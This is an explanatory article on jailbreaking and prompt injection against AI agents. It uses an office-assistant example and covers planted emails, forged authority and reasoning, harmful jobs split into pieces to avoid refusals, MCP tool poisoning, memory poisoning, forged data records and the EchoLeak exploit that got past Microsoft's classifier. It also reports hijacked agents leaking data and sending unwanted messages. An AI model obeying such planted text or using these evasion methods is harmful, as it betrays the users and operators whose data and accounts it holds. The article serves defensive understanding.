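# Jailbreaking AI agents with plain-language instructions: how the attacks work and how to defend an application

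## What it means to jailbreak an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can send email, change files, or run code. Jailbreaking an agent means using only words to get it to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. The words may come from the user, or from a third party who has put them in a web page or email that the agent will read. Most of the current worry about agents is about third-party attacks.

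### The parts of an agent

A language model takes text and computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Developers also train the model on examples of instructions carried out correctly, which makes it likely to continue a request with an answer.

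A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. In a chat product, the context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of a software developer's posts, describes the sequence as literally a list of integers, which removes any difference between instructions and other text. Developers do mark the parts with role tags, which label a passage as the system's, the user's, a tool's or the model's own, but these tags are also just tokens in the list. They are intended to set an order of authority. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands.

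A developer turns a model into an agent by describing tools in its context. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software around the model executes the call, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final answer. Since the model only produces text, the software has to carry out any action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and can therefore block it.

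An office assistant might have three tools: one reads an employee's inbox, one searches the company's files, and one sends mail from her account. When she asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the model writes a call to the inbox tool, the software pastes a dozen emails into the context, and the model writes the summary. If she asked it to answer a client's question about a contract, the assistant would also search the files and send a reply. Some of the emails are untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the developer or the user could have written or altered, because anyone who knows her address can send her a message.

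### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that an application's model follows as if it were an instruction from the developer or user. In direct injection, the person using the application types the text. For example, an employee might word a request so that the assistant shows her a salary file that the developer told it to withhold. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads. For example, a supplier's email might include a line telling the assistant to find a price list and send it outside the company. When an employee asks for a summary of the email, the assistant could follow that instruction too.

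People found the flaw before they settled on a name for it. Preamble, an AI security company, reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and went public that September with *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days after the private report, a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, were open to "a prompt-injection attack"; Willison has since credited that user with the term. The term spread only in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which the model was asked to translate a text, the text contained an instruction to print something else, and the model followed that instruction. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases.

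All of this was direct injection, in which people attacked applications they were using themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't have to be the one typing, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. The paper also foresaw a case very like the office assistant, in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, fetches private data and mails it out without human involvement.

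The meaning of "jailbreak" is less settled. In a March 2024 post, Willison reserves the word for attacks on the safety training built into a model, such as coaxing a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm. He uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that combine trusted and untrusted text. Others count some or all jailbreaks as prompt injection. Ye and colleagues include the many chat jailbreaks in which a user's message imitates a more privileged role, and treat the hijacking of agents as the other main kind of prompt injection. Pillar Security, a vendor, reports that two widely used catalogues, OWASP's list of the top risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Sander Schulhoff writes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that he changed his mind about the distinction after a public discussion involving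 Goodside, Willison and Greshake.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, as Willison acknowledges. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat software that looks for injections. For agents, the broad sense of "jailbreak", any subversion by words, is more useful. The operator of the office assistant has forbidden it to mail price lists to strangers, and cares little whether the words that got around this rule came from the employee or the supplier.

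A buyer of security products, however, needs the narrow distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection. Willison imagines a detector that its vendor sells as protection against prompt injection but has trained on jailbreaks. It stops the napalm request, even wrapped in a sentimental story, but lets through an email asking the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Nothing in the email is objectionable in itself, and the employee might well ask for the same thing. It is an attack because of who wrote it, which a filter trained on forbidden subjects cannot detect.

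### What changes when the model can act

When a jailbroken chatbot misbehaves, it shows text to the person who asked for it. According to Willison, the usual harm is an embarrassing screenshot. In theory, the worst case is that the chatbot helps someone commit a crime, but he had heard of no real example by early 2024.

When an agent is jailbroken, the harm is an action it takes. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a demonstration against the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The company's own automated attacker placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took its contents as authoritative, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. The attack required no mistake by the user, who had made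 one harmless request. OpenAI found this attack in-house and used it to harden the product.

The agent also acts with its user's privileges. OpenAI acknowledges that a browser agent can take many of the same actions as its user, so a successful attack could in principle have equally broad effects, such as forwarding mail, sending money or deleting files in the cloud. This access also makes attacks harder to detect. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes authentication tokens leaking into a public support thread without triggering an alert, because every step used the agent's own credentials and approved tools and so looked normal in the log.

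The attacker writes instructions in plain language and leaves them where the agent will find them. Greshake and colleagues point out that this takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model.

Much of this has precedents. Phishing emails, worms and programs that misuse their privileges are decades old, and Greshake and colleagues deliberately built their list of threats from existing ones. Applications also differ in how exposed they are. In one of Willison's examples, an injected translation service starts talking like a pirate, which does no real harm, and he says the severity depends entirely on what the application can do. What is new is that a plain sentence in a document can set off a chain of privileged operations, where earlier mail programs and file searches would have treated it only as text to display. That seems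 enough to call it a separate category of threat. It also means that the danger to the office assistant comes from a combination of three conditions: outsiders can write to it, it can read private files, and it can send mail.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection and implies that the two attacks have a similar cause. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a program inserts a visitor's input directly into the text of a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL in place of a username and have the database run it. The established protection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets that input as a command.

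Anyone who has fixed SQL injection by separating instructions from data will look for the same fix in prompts. Willison did so in the post that popularised the name "prompt injection", where he wished for a way to give the model its instructions and its data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took the two separately and was still open to attack through the data. Four days later, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the model architectures of the time.

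People kept comparing prompt injection to SQL injection even after the comparison's author came to doubt it. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C. He had noticed that colleagues with a background in web security assumed the two problems were alike, and he thinks this assumption is dangerous.

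David C argues that language models lack the distinction between instructions and data that databases have. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries work because they enforce this existing distinction. A language model, however, predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling it to approve him, the request and the hidden sentence both feed the same prediction. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, mark the data as data, or scan for attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has.

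Ye and colleagues looked inside several models and found that they do distinguish between roles, but mainly by the style of the text and hardly by its tag. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage was in. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, it gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and gave the user's words 3%. The reasoning still scored 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's. In a related test, they put text phrased like a user's request inside the output of a tool. If the boundary between roles worked, the text would have been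 classed as tool output nearly 100% of the time, but the models' scores stayed below 20%.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. It is therefore fairer to say that a trained model can roughly distinguish between speakers, largely by cues that an attacker can imitate. This is enough to stop many crude attacks. In another of the paper's experiments, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models. But it is not a security boundary of the kind a database has, so David C's argument still holds on the point that matters to a defender.

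A team that accepts the comparison with SQL injection will look for a prompt equivalent of the parameterised query, or for a product that claims to be one, and may connect the office assistant to the company's files because it expects a patch. David C recalls that SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites used SQL and few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. This time there would be no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

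### The confusable deputy

David C proposes an older idea instead, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The supplier in the earlier example cannot search the company's files, but its email gets the assistant, which has access, to search them and mail out the result. The company's access controls don't block this because an authorised program is making an authorised request.

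In conventional software, a developer can fix a confused deputy, for instance by having the program check whose authority is behind each request. A language model can't make that check dependably because it receives everyone's words in the same sequence, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, makes a similar criticism of AI browsers in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), saying that users are delegating authority to a system without strong isolation or a clear permission model.

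This shifts a defender's attention from the text to the tools. At worst, an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to every tool the agent can call, and the team can list those actions before it has seen an attack. For the office assistant, they include reading the employee's mail, searching the company's files and writing to anyone in her name. Ordinary software can shorten the list by restricting what the agent may do, especially after an outsider's text has entered its context. Some risk will remain, and if the company cannot accept it, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

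Willison takes a stricter view than David C, who talks of managing the risk, which leaves room for measures that only make a successful attack less likely. Willison considers a security defence that works 99% of the time a failure, because a motivated attacker will look for the other 1%. He objects to relying on such measures alone to protect private data.

### The agent as an employee who can be conned

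OpenAI's undated explainer, *Understanding prompt injections*, instead compares the problem to phishing and calls it a type of social engineering, which means manipulating people through deception. The company's post about the Atlas browser says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the attacks that now work best on real products look like plausible business correspondence. Early injections were blunt orders, which models have become better at ignoring. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 was written as a friendly follow-up about a restructuring. It included the improper request among routine action items and said the assistant was authorized to carry it out. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says software that screens incoming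 text seldom catches such messages, because doing so amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary background.

OpenAI suggests thinking of an agent as a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker acts for an employer but spends all day listening to third parties, some of whom are lying. Because the worker may be fooled, a sensible employer limits the possible losses by capping refunds and having other systems flag suspicious messages. Developers who connect a model to an application should build in the controls they would place on a human in the same job. Few companies would let a new temp send internal files to an unknown address because an email told her to, so the office assistant should not be able to do that either.

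The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, written in response to the Atlas post, calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. The Decoder argues that con artists exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, which training can help people resist, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work and needs a technical fix from OpenAI. It says that equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. It concludes that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until the flaw is fixed.

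The Decoder seems to be right about the mechanism. A clerk who opens a letter from a stranger may believe what it says, but she knows that it came from a stranger and not from her manager. The experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can fail to make even that distinction. The analogy is also inexact in other ways. Willison notes that social consequences keep a trusted friend honest and that no AI system is accountable in this way. An attacker can also rehearse on a copy of an agent, which is impossible with a clerk. OpenAI's automated attacker repeatedly tried its emails on a simulated copy of the agent and revised them based on the responses before settling on one.

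The criticism about responsibility is partly fair to the Atlas post, which ends by advising users to stay logged out where they can, read confirmation requests carefully and keep their instructions narrow. It is much less fair to the March 2026 argument, in which the limits are built into the system around the agent and work whether or not the user is paying attention.

The deputy and gullible employee comparisons suggest nearly the same approach to securing an application today, which is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do. They differ on what to expect from better models. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human could, though it adds that such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. If the problem is gullibility, a defender might reasonably loosen the controls as models improve. David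 C's argument gives no reason to loosen them, because a more intelligent model would still receive the developer's instructions and the supplier's email as one run of tokens. The Decoder would have defenders keep agents away from sensitive work for now and press the vendor for a fix, which is prudent advice for a bank but not much use to a company whose staff already use the assistant.

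## How planted text takes control of an agent

An attacker who plants text never runs a program on the company's machines, because the company's own software carries out the planted instructions. The attacker needs little beyond the text itself, as an attack on the office assistant shows.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose the supplier sends the employee an email about next quarter's deliveries. Most of it is ordinary, but one paragraph is an instruction for the assistant to find the current price list in the company's files and send a copy to an outside address, supposedly to finish processing the message. The mail server scans the email for malware and checks that it came from the domain it names. The email passes both checks because it contains no malware and the supplier did send it.

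The next morning the employee asks the assistant to summarise her overnight mail and deal with anything the suppliers need. The software checks that she is logged in, adds her request to the context after the system prompt and tool descriptions, and runs the model. It leaves the model to interpret the request, including what "anything the suppliers need" covers.

The model writes a call to the inbox tool. The software can check whether the tool exists, whether the inputs have the right form, and whether her account may open this mailbox. Everything is in order, so it fetches a dozen emails. Each email arrives as a record with labelled fields, and different parties control different fields. In the email example from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the mail service supplies the sender's address and the message number, while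 whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body. A conventional mail program keeps these fields apart, but the assistant's software turns the whole record into text and adds it to the context, tagged as tool output.

The context now contains the developer's rules, the employee's request, the model's tool call and twelve emails, one of which includes the supplier's paragraph. Unless the developer has added a filter, the software has checked only that this text fits within the model's length limit.

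The software runs the model again, and the attack's success depends on whether the model writes the summary or another tool call. No program checks who is entitled to ask for the price list, so the model has to judge. Ye and colleagues found that models identify speakers mainly by style, so the model may mistake the supplier's request for the employee's. In this case it does, and it writes a call to the file search.

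The software checks that the search is well formed and that the employee is allowed to read the price list. Both checks pass, so it adds the list to the context and runs the model again. The model now writes a call to send an email to the address the supplier chose, with the list attached. The software checks that the address is valid and that the employee's account can send email. Writing to outsiders is part of the assistant's job, so unless the developer has set a rule about recipients or attachments, the software sends the email and the supplier receives the company's price list.

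On its last run, the model writes the summary she asked for. If the summary leaves out the extra email, she will find out only if she checks her sent folder.

At every step, the software checked whether the action was well-formed and permitted, but left the model to judge its purpose. OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of a source and a sink, two ideas from conventional security engineering. The source is a way to influence the system, here the supplier's email. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, here sending mail. An attacker needs both, plus wording that gets the model to use the sink.

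### Orders and claims of authority

The crudest planted text is a command to ignore earlier instructions and do something else. This worked on early models because their developers had trained them to follow instructions but had trained them little on hostile text. According to OpenAI, an attacker could add instructions for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow them.

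Such orders now mostly fail. Choi and colleagues ran 935 injections from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and banking tasks, against an agent with no defence beyond the model's own training, and 0.2% succeeded. But Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an injection for two reasons: it may detect that the text came from a tool, or the text may resemble attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance still works when an attack is reworded, and they argue that current models rely mainly on the second. If they are right, the 0.2% rate applies only to a fixed set of familiar attacks, and an attacker who keeps rewording will succeed more often.

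An attacker can reword an order to claim authority, for example by writing the supplier's paragraph as a note from the employee or the IT department. To test how well such claims work without proof, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 wrappers around one fixed command to send out a file. They varied who each wrapper said was speaking and hid the wrappers in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They then ranked the wrappers by how closely the command resembled a user's message in the model's internal activity. Wrappers that named the user as the speaker made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%. The agent was also more likely to send the file when the resemblance was closer, so claiming authority can help an attack even without proof.

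Planted text may work best when it imitates the model's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers train them to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to a command hidden in a web page. The command alone had failed against nearly every model they tried, but with the forgery it succeeded in 56–70% of attempts. In a chat version of the experiment, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Rewriting the same arguments in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have treated the forgeries as conclusions they had already reached, and so not to have examined the logic. Developers can train newer models to resist this imitation, though that would again protect only against a known pattern.

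### A pretext that fits the task

OpenAI published an email used in a 2025 attack on ChatGPT. The email, about a restructuring, combined a claim of authority with a plausible errand. Its three action items for the reader were to finish some role descriptions, check budgets with Finance, and find an employee's name and address in another message. Further down, it contained an instruction for the recipient's assistant to submit those details to what was described as a compliance validation system.

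The attack's 50% success rate comes from tests of a single user request. The user asked for deep research on that day's emails and told the agent to read and check every source that might have information about her new employee process. This helped the attacker because it sent the agent from one message to the next, gave it broad permission to look things up, and concerned the same subject as the hostile email. A request for a list of senders would have given the attacker much less to exploit. The 50% is therefore evidence that the attack can work under favourable conditions, not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use. But an attacker can often guess what people will ask. Someone in personnel will eventually ask about new employees, and someone in purchasing will ask about suppliers.

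A pretext that fits the task works because an agent has to use what it reads. If a client writes that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday, a good assistant changes the calendar. An assistant that ignored every request in an email would be useless for handling email. In the planted paragraph, the attacker asks for one more step of the same kind, and the model has to judge whether the user would want it.

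*MobileProbe* (2026), a security evaluation of agents that operate phone apps, includes several attacks of this sort. In one, the user asks the agent to confirm a meeting by email. In a planted passage, the attacker claims that the sender's phone number has changed and asks for a second confirmation by text message. The agent sends the email and also texts the meeting time to the attacker. In another, a promotional message in a product description leads a shopping agent to order two sets of temporary tattoos when the user wanted one. In both cases, the agent does most of what the user asked for, so the user has little reason to look more closely.

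### When the user is the attacker

The person typing to an agent can use pretexts too. Unlike the supplier, she doesn't need to pose as someone with authority, because the model is supposed to follow her instructions. An employee who wants the salary file might claim to be preparing a payroll audit. Someone who really was preparing one could type the same request, and the model usually can't check whether the claim is true.

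Spies have used this method on a large scale. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who told the company's model, Claude, that they worked for a legitimate firm. This role-play was the key, according to Anthropic, which is quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*.

They also divided their operation into smaller tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites the campaign as a reason for studying that technique. The researchers built 253 harmful jobs, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records, in a simulated company with working databases, file storage and messaging. They gave each job to seven agents twice, first as a single request and then as a series of about six smaller requests, wiping the conversation after each one. Six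 of the agents refused 88–96% of the jobs when they saw them whole. When the jobs came in pieces, those six agents refused at least one piece in only 6–17% of them. The share of jobs they completed in full rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%.

The harm in such a job comes from combining an ordinary action with a particular detail. Adding a row to a database table is routine, for example, but it becomes harmful when the row is a backdated entry in an audit log. Kothamasu and colleagues used a language model to divide the jobs so that no single request contained both the action and the detail that made it harmful. They then showed the requests one at a time to three models trained to spot harmful content, which labelled about 97% of them benign. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which studies the same technique, the attacker doesn't need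 to trick the model at all, because each question deserves an honest answer.

Kothamasu and colleagues designed their jobs to divide cleanly, and they wiped the conversation between requests so that the agents never saw the whole job. This was meant to imitate an attacker who spreads the requests over several accounts. An employee using one account at work leaves a longer trail. Even so, the agents' safety training accounted for few of the failures. At least two-thirds of the divided jobs that fell short did so because the agent tried and made a mistake.

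The two kinds of attacker call for different protection. Marking the supplier's email as untrusted might help against the supplier, but not against an employee whose messages the model is meant to follow. The access the assistant has on her behalf limits what she can get. If it can open only the files she could open herself, a false story about an audit won't get her any others.

### Instructions in a tool's description

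Outsiders can also put text into the context through the tools themselves. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting a model to tools that other people may run. Each connected MCP server supplies a plain-language description of each of its tools, and the software copies these descriptions into the context so that the model can choose between the tools. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* described an attack called tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model receives but the user normally never sees.

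Suppose the company adds a free tool for booking meeting rooms to the office assistant. Its description explains how to book a room, then says that company policy requires a copy of all outgoing mail to go to a certain address. Even if the employee never books a room, the description is in the context whenever she asks the assistant to write to a client, and the assistant sends the copy through the company's own mail tool. *MCPTox* (2025), a set of tests for this attack, contrasts it with other indirect injections, such as those in web pages and emails, which can affect the model only after a tool has fetched them. A poisoned description already influences the model while it decides which tool to call, and can make it use other, trusted tools for the attacker's purpose.

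Choi and colleagues note that the system prompt typically includes the tool descriptions, so an attacker's text in a tool description appears beside the developer's own rules, in the part of the context with the most authority. The added instruction also doesn't look out of place, because a description is supposed to contain directions for use.

The model also has little information about a tool besides its description. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analysing the protocol's security, reports that agents often choose, run or even modify tools based only on their descriptions, without considering what the tools actually do. The software checks that a call supplies the inputs a tool has declared, but not whether the tool's description is true. Willison, commenting on the protocol, wrote that models will "trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

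### Text that waits in memory

In the attack on the price list, the damage ends once the employee's request is complete, but many assistants keep notes about contacts, deadlines and preferences from one session to the next. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the software builds each new context partly from the saved notes, and the model can edit those notes as it works. In an attack called memory poisoning, an attacker can use an email to get a sentence into the notes, and that sentence can then affect later sessions even if nobody opens the email again.

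Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this attack on an assistant much like the running example, which reads an office worker's mail and calendar. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address in a note. Later the user asks it to write to that colleague, the software retrieves the note because it matches the request, and the message goes to the attacker. The attacker can't control what the user will ask, but can word the email to resemble a likely request, which makes the software more likely to retrieve the resulting note.

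Across 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four language models, the false information reached the assistant's memory about 98% of the time and changed what the assistant did in about 60% of cases. The models were mostly small or inexpensive and the working week was simulated, so the exact rates may not carry over to a particular product. The 98% rate is still informative because it follows from how the memories work. They tend to save everything, and few of them treat a stranger's text differently from the user's.

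Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two versions, one as a firm order and the other as a polite request or statement of false fact. The polite version was much harder to detect as an injection and still changed the assistant's behaviour. It did poorly mainly where the attacker wanted the assistant to break a limit the user had set, such as never sending mail without review. In those cases, the agents tended to treat the polite version as an optional guideline. The memory's design also affected how well attacks worked. ExpeL stores records of past successes for the model to imitate, whereas the other systems mostly store facts. ExpeL was the least susceptible to poisoned memories, but it followed 92% of ordinary injections, which failed almost completely against most of the other systems.

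A user might notice if an assistant announces that it has updated its notes, so Zhang and colleagues set a stricter test. An attack counted only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't mention it in its reply, and acted on it in a later session. They trained a model to write the hostile emails by having it practise on a local imitation of a personal agent. The model then had one email and no feedback to succeed against real agent software, and did so in 87.5% of 56 test cases on one product and 71.4% on another. Some of these agents also check the inbox on a schedule and alert the user only when something meets a condition she has set, so an email can poison the agent's memory while she is away.

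In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that most demonstrations of memory poisoning have come from researchers and that attackers aren't yet using it widely. He expects attackers to adopt it as a quiet way to keep their access, since no malicious program has to keep running.

### Forged facts and no order at all

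The memory attack put a false address in the body of an email, where anyone can write anything. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described an attack they call agent data injection, which can also forge the information that accompanies the message.

Software that passes emails to a model uses punctuation to separate one email from the next, and the sender's name from the body. An attacker can exploit this by writing an email whose body contains text laid out like the start of another email, with a colleague's name in the sender field. The mail service has delivered one message from a stranger, but the model's input appears to contain two, one of them from the colleague. If the employee then asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in that colleague's latest email, the assistant sends it to an address the attacker supplied.

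Older attacks such as SQL injection also insert punctuation, but it has to be exactly right because a database reads its input by strict rules. The standard precaution is to mark punctuation in outside text so that the program treats it as ordinary characters. Language models are less strict. Choi and colleagues found that models often treated marked punctuation as if it were unmarked, and that several kinds of plainly wrong punctuation worked about as well. Forging a whole record mattered more than getting the punctuation right. Whole forged records succeeded in 31–43% of trials, depending on the model, and loose forged fields in only 12–20%.

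They set out the difference from ordinary injection in two formulas. Let $I$ be the instructions from the developer and user. Let $D_T$ be trusted data, which the tool or the agent's software generates, and $D_U$ untrusted data, which outsiders can write. The attacker adds some text $D_A$ to the untrusted data. (The sign $\Vert$ means that one text is embedded in another.) In an ordinary injection, the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

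$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In agent data injection, it produces almost the same output as if that text were part of the trusted data, and the instructions stay as they were:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions of the attack on products in use. Against the browser agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, they planted a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same identifying number as the shop's real "Buy Now" button. An agent that was only summarising reviews would try to click "Read More" and place an order instead. Against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, they posted a comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer, so an agent told to apply the maintainer's fix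 ran the attacker's command. The third version, against the same coding agents, forged the record of a check that the agent had never run, and the agent then merged malicious code without reviewing it. Most of these products asked the user to approve the action first, but the request gave little or no sign that anything was wrong. The browser attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

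Researchers added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo to compare them with ordinary injection. The unprotected agent had followed 0.2% of the planted orders, but the forged data succeeded against it 49% of the time. Most of the added defences the researchers tried barely helped or stopped only some of the attacks, because the defences were designed to catch orders.

The attacker needs to know how the agent lays out its data. This is fairly easy to find out for open-source tools and programs that run on a user's machine. If the layout exists only on a vendor's servers, the attacker must get the model to reveal it, which may fail. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research. Woohyuk Choi told the outlet that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix.

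Agent data injection doesn't quite fit the usual definition of prompt injection, because the attacker plants no instruction for the model to obey. The assistant that mails the contract to the wrong address is acting on the employee's instruction.

Choi and colleagues nevertheless class their attack as indirect prompt injection, because they define that family as attacks in which the model mistakes an outsider's text for another part of the context. The earlier *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) instead distinguishes prompt injection from "data injection", its term for hostile data that contains no explicit order. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it, and the guide turns out to be malicious. The user herself told the agent to follow whatever it found, and no one forged the guide's origin.

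David C's definition of prompt injection fits all of these cases best. He says developers cause it when they put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. That covers a forged sender as well as a planted instruction. A team that looks only for planted instructions could test the office assistant, find that nearly all of them fail, and connect it to the contract files without having checked for forged senders. It would do better to ask whether an outsider could have written anything that the assistant's next action depends on, including the address on the email it is about to send.

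## Attacks on applications in use

Researchers have hijacked many commercial agents, and thousands of web pages contain instructions aimed at agents, but planted text has done confirmed damage in few public cases. The best documented is the compromise of Cline, a coding assistant, in February 2026. Vendors and reporters use phrases such as "real-world attack" for demonstrations, attempts and harmful attacks alike. A team deciding whether to connect an office assistant to its mail therefore has to check whether each case shows that a product could be hijacked, that somebody tried to hijack it, or that an attack harmed a victim.

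### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. The attack became public that June as EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws.

The attack started with one email from outside the company. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the team addressed the email's instructions to the employee who received it and never mentioned AI. This wording got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. Copilot answers a question by searching for relevant material and adding it to the context, so the team also had to make the search pick out this email. They wrote a long email with sections on common personnel topics, such as onboarding and leave,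 and repeated the instructions in each section. A question about any of those topics could then bring the email into the context.

Copilot could search everything the employee could open, including her mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The email told it to choose the most sensitive information in its context. An attacker could therefore get the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched to answer her question, but not the company's whole archive. The fetched material may well include the document she was asking about.

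*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot couldn't send mail on its own, so the data had to leave by another route. The email made Copilot put an image in its answer and write the stolen information into the image's web address. Browsers request images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data. Microsoft had two protections against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The page also loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service, part of Teams, would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on. The email had also asked Copilot not to cite it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

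Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and images from outside content, and that the patches reportedly let companies keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These changes limit what can enter Copilot's context and what can leave it, but the model can still mistake an outsider's request for the employee's.

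The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here describes the product, since there were no known victims. The stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, so Microsoft was better placed than its customers to look for signs of abuse. An employee who saw a broken image would have had no reason to report it.

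The EchoLeak demonstration is strong evidence because Microsoft confirmed the flaw by patching it, and the attack got past protections that many smaller companies don't have. Ravia's claim that existing public guardrails don't stop this class of attack should carry less weight, because his post goes on to offer Aim's own guardrails. EchoLeak also shows that removing the office assistant's mail tool would not make it safe to show the assistant private files and strangers' emails together, because the window that displays its answers can send data too.

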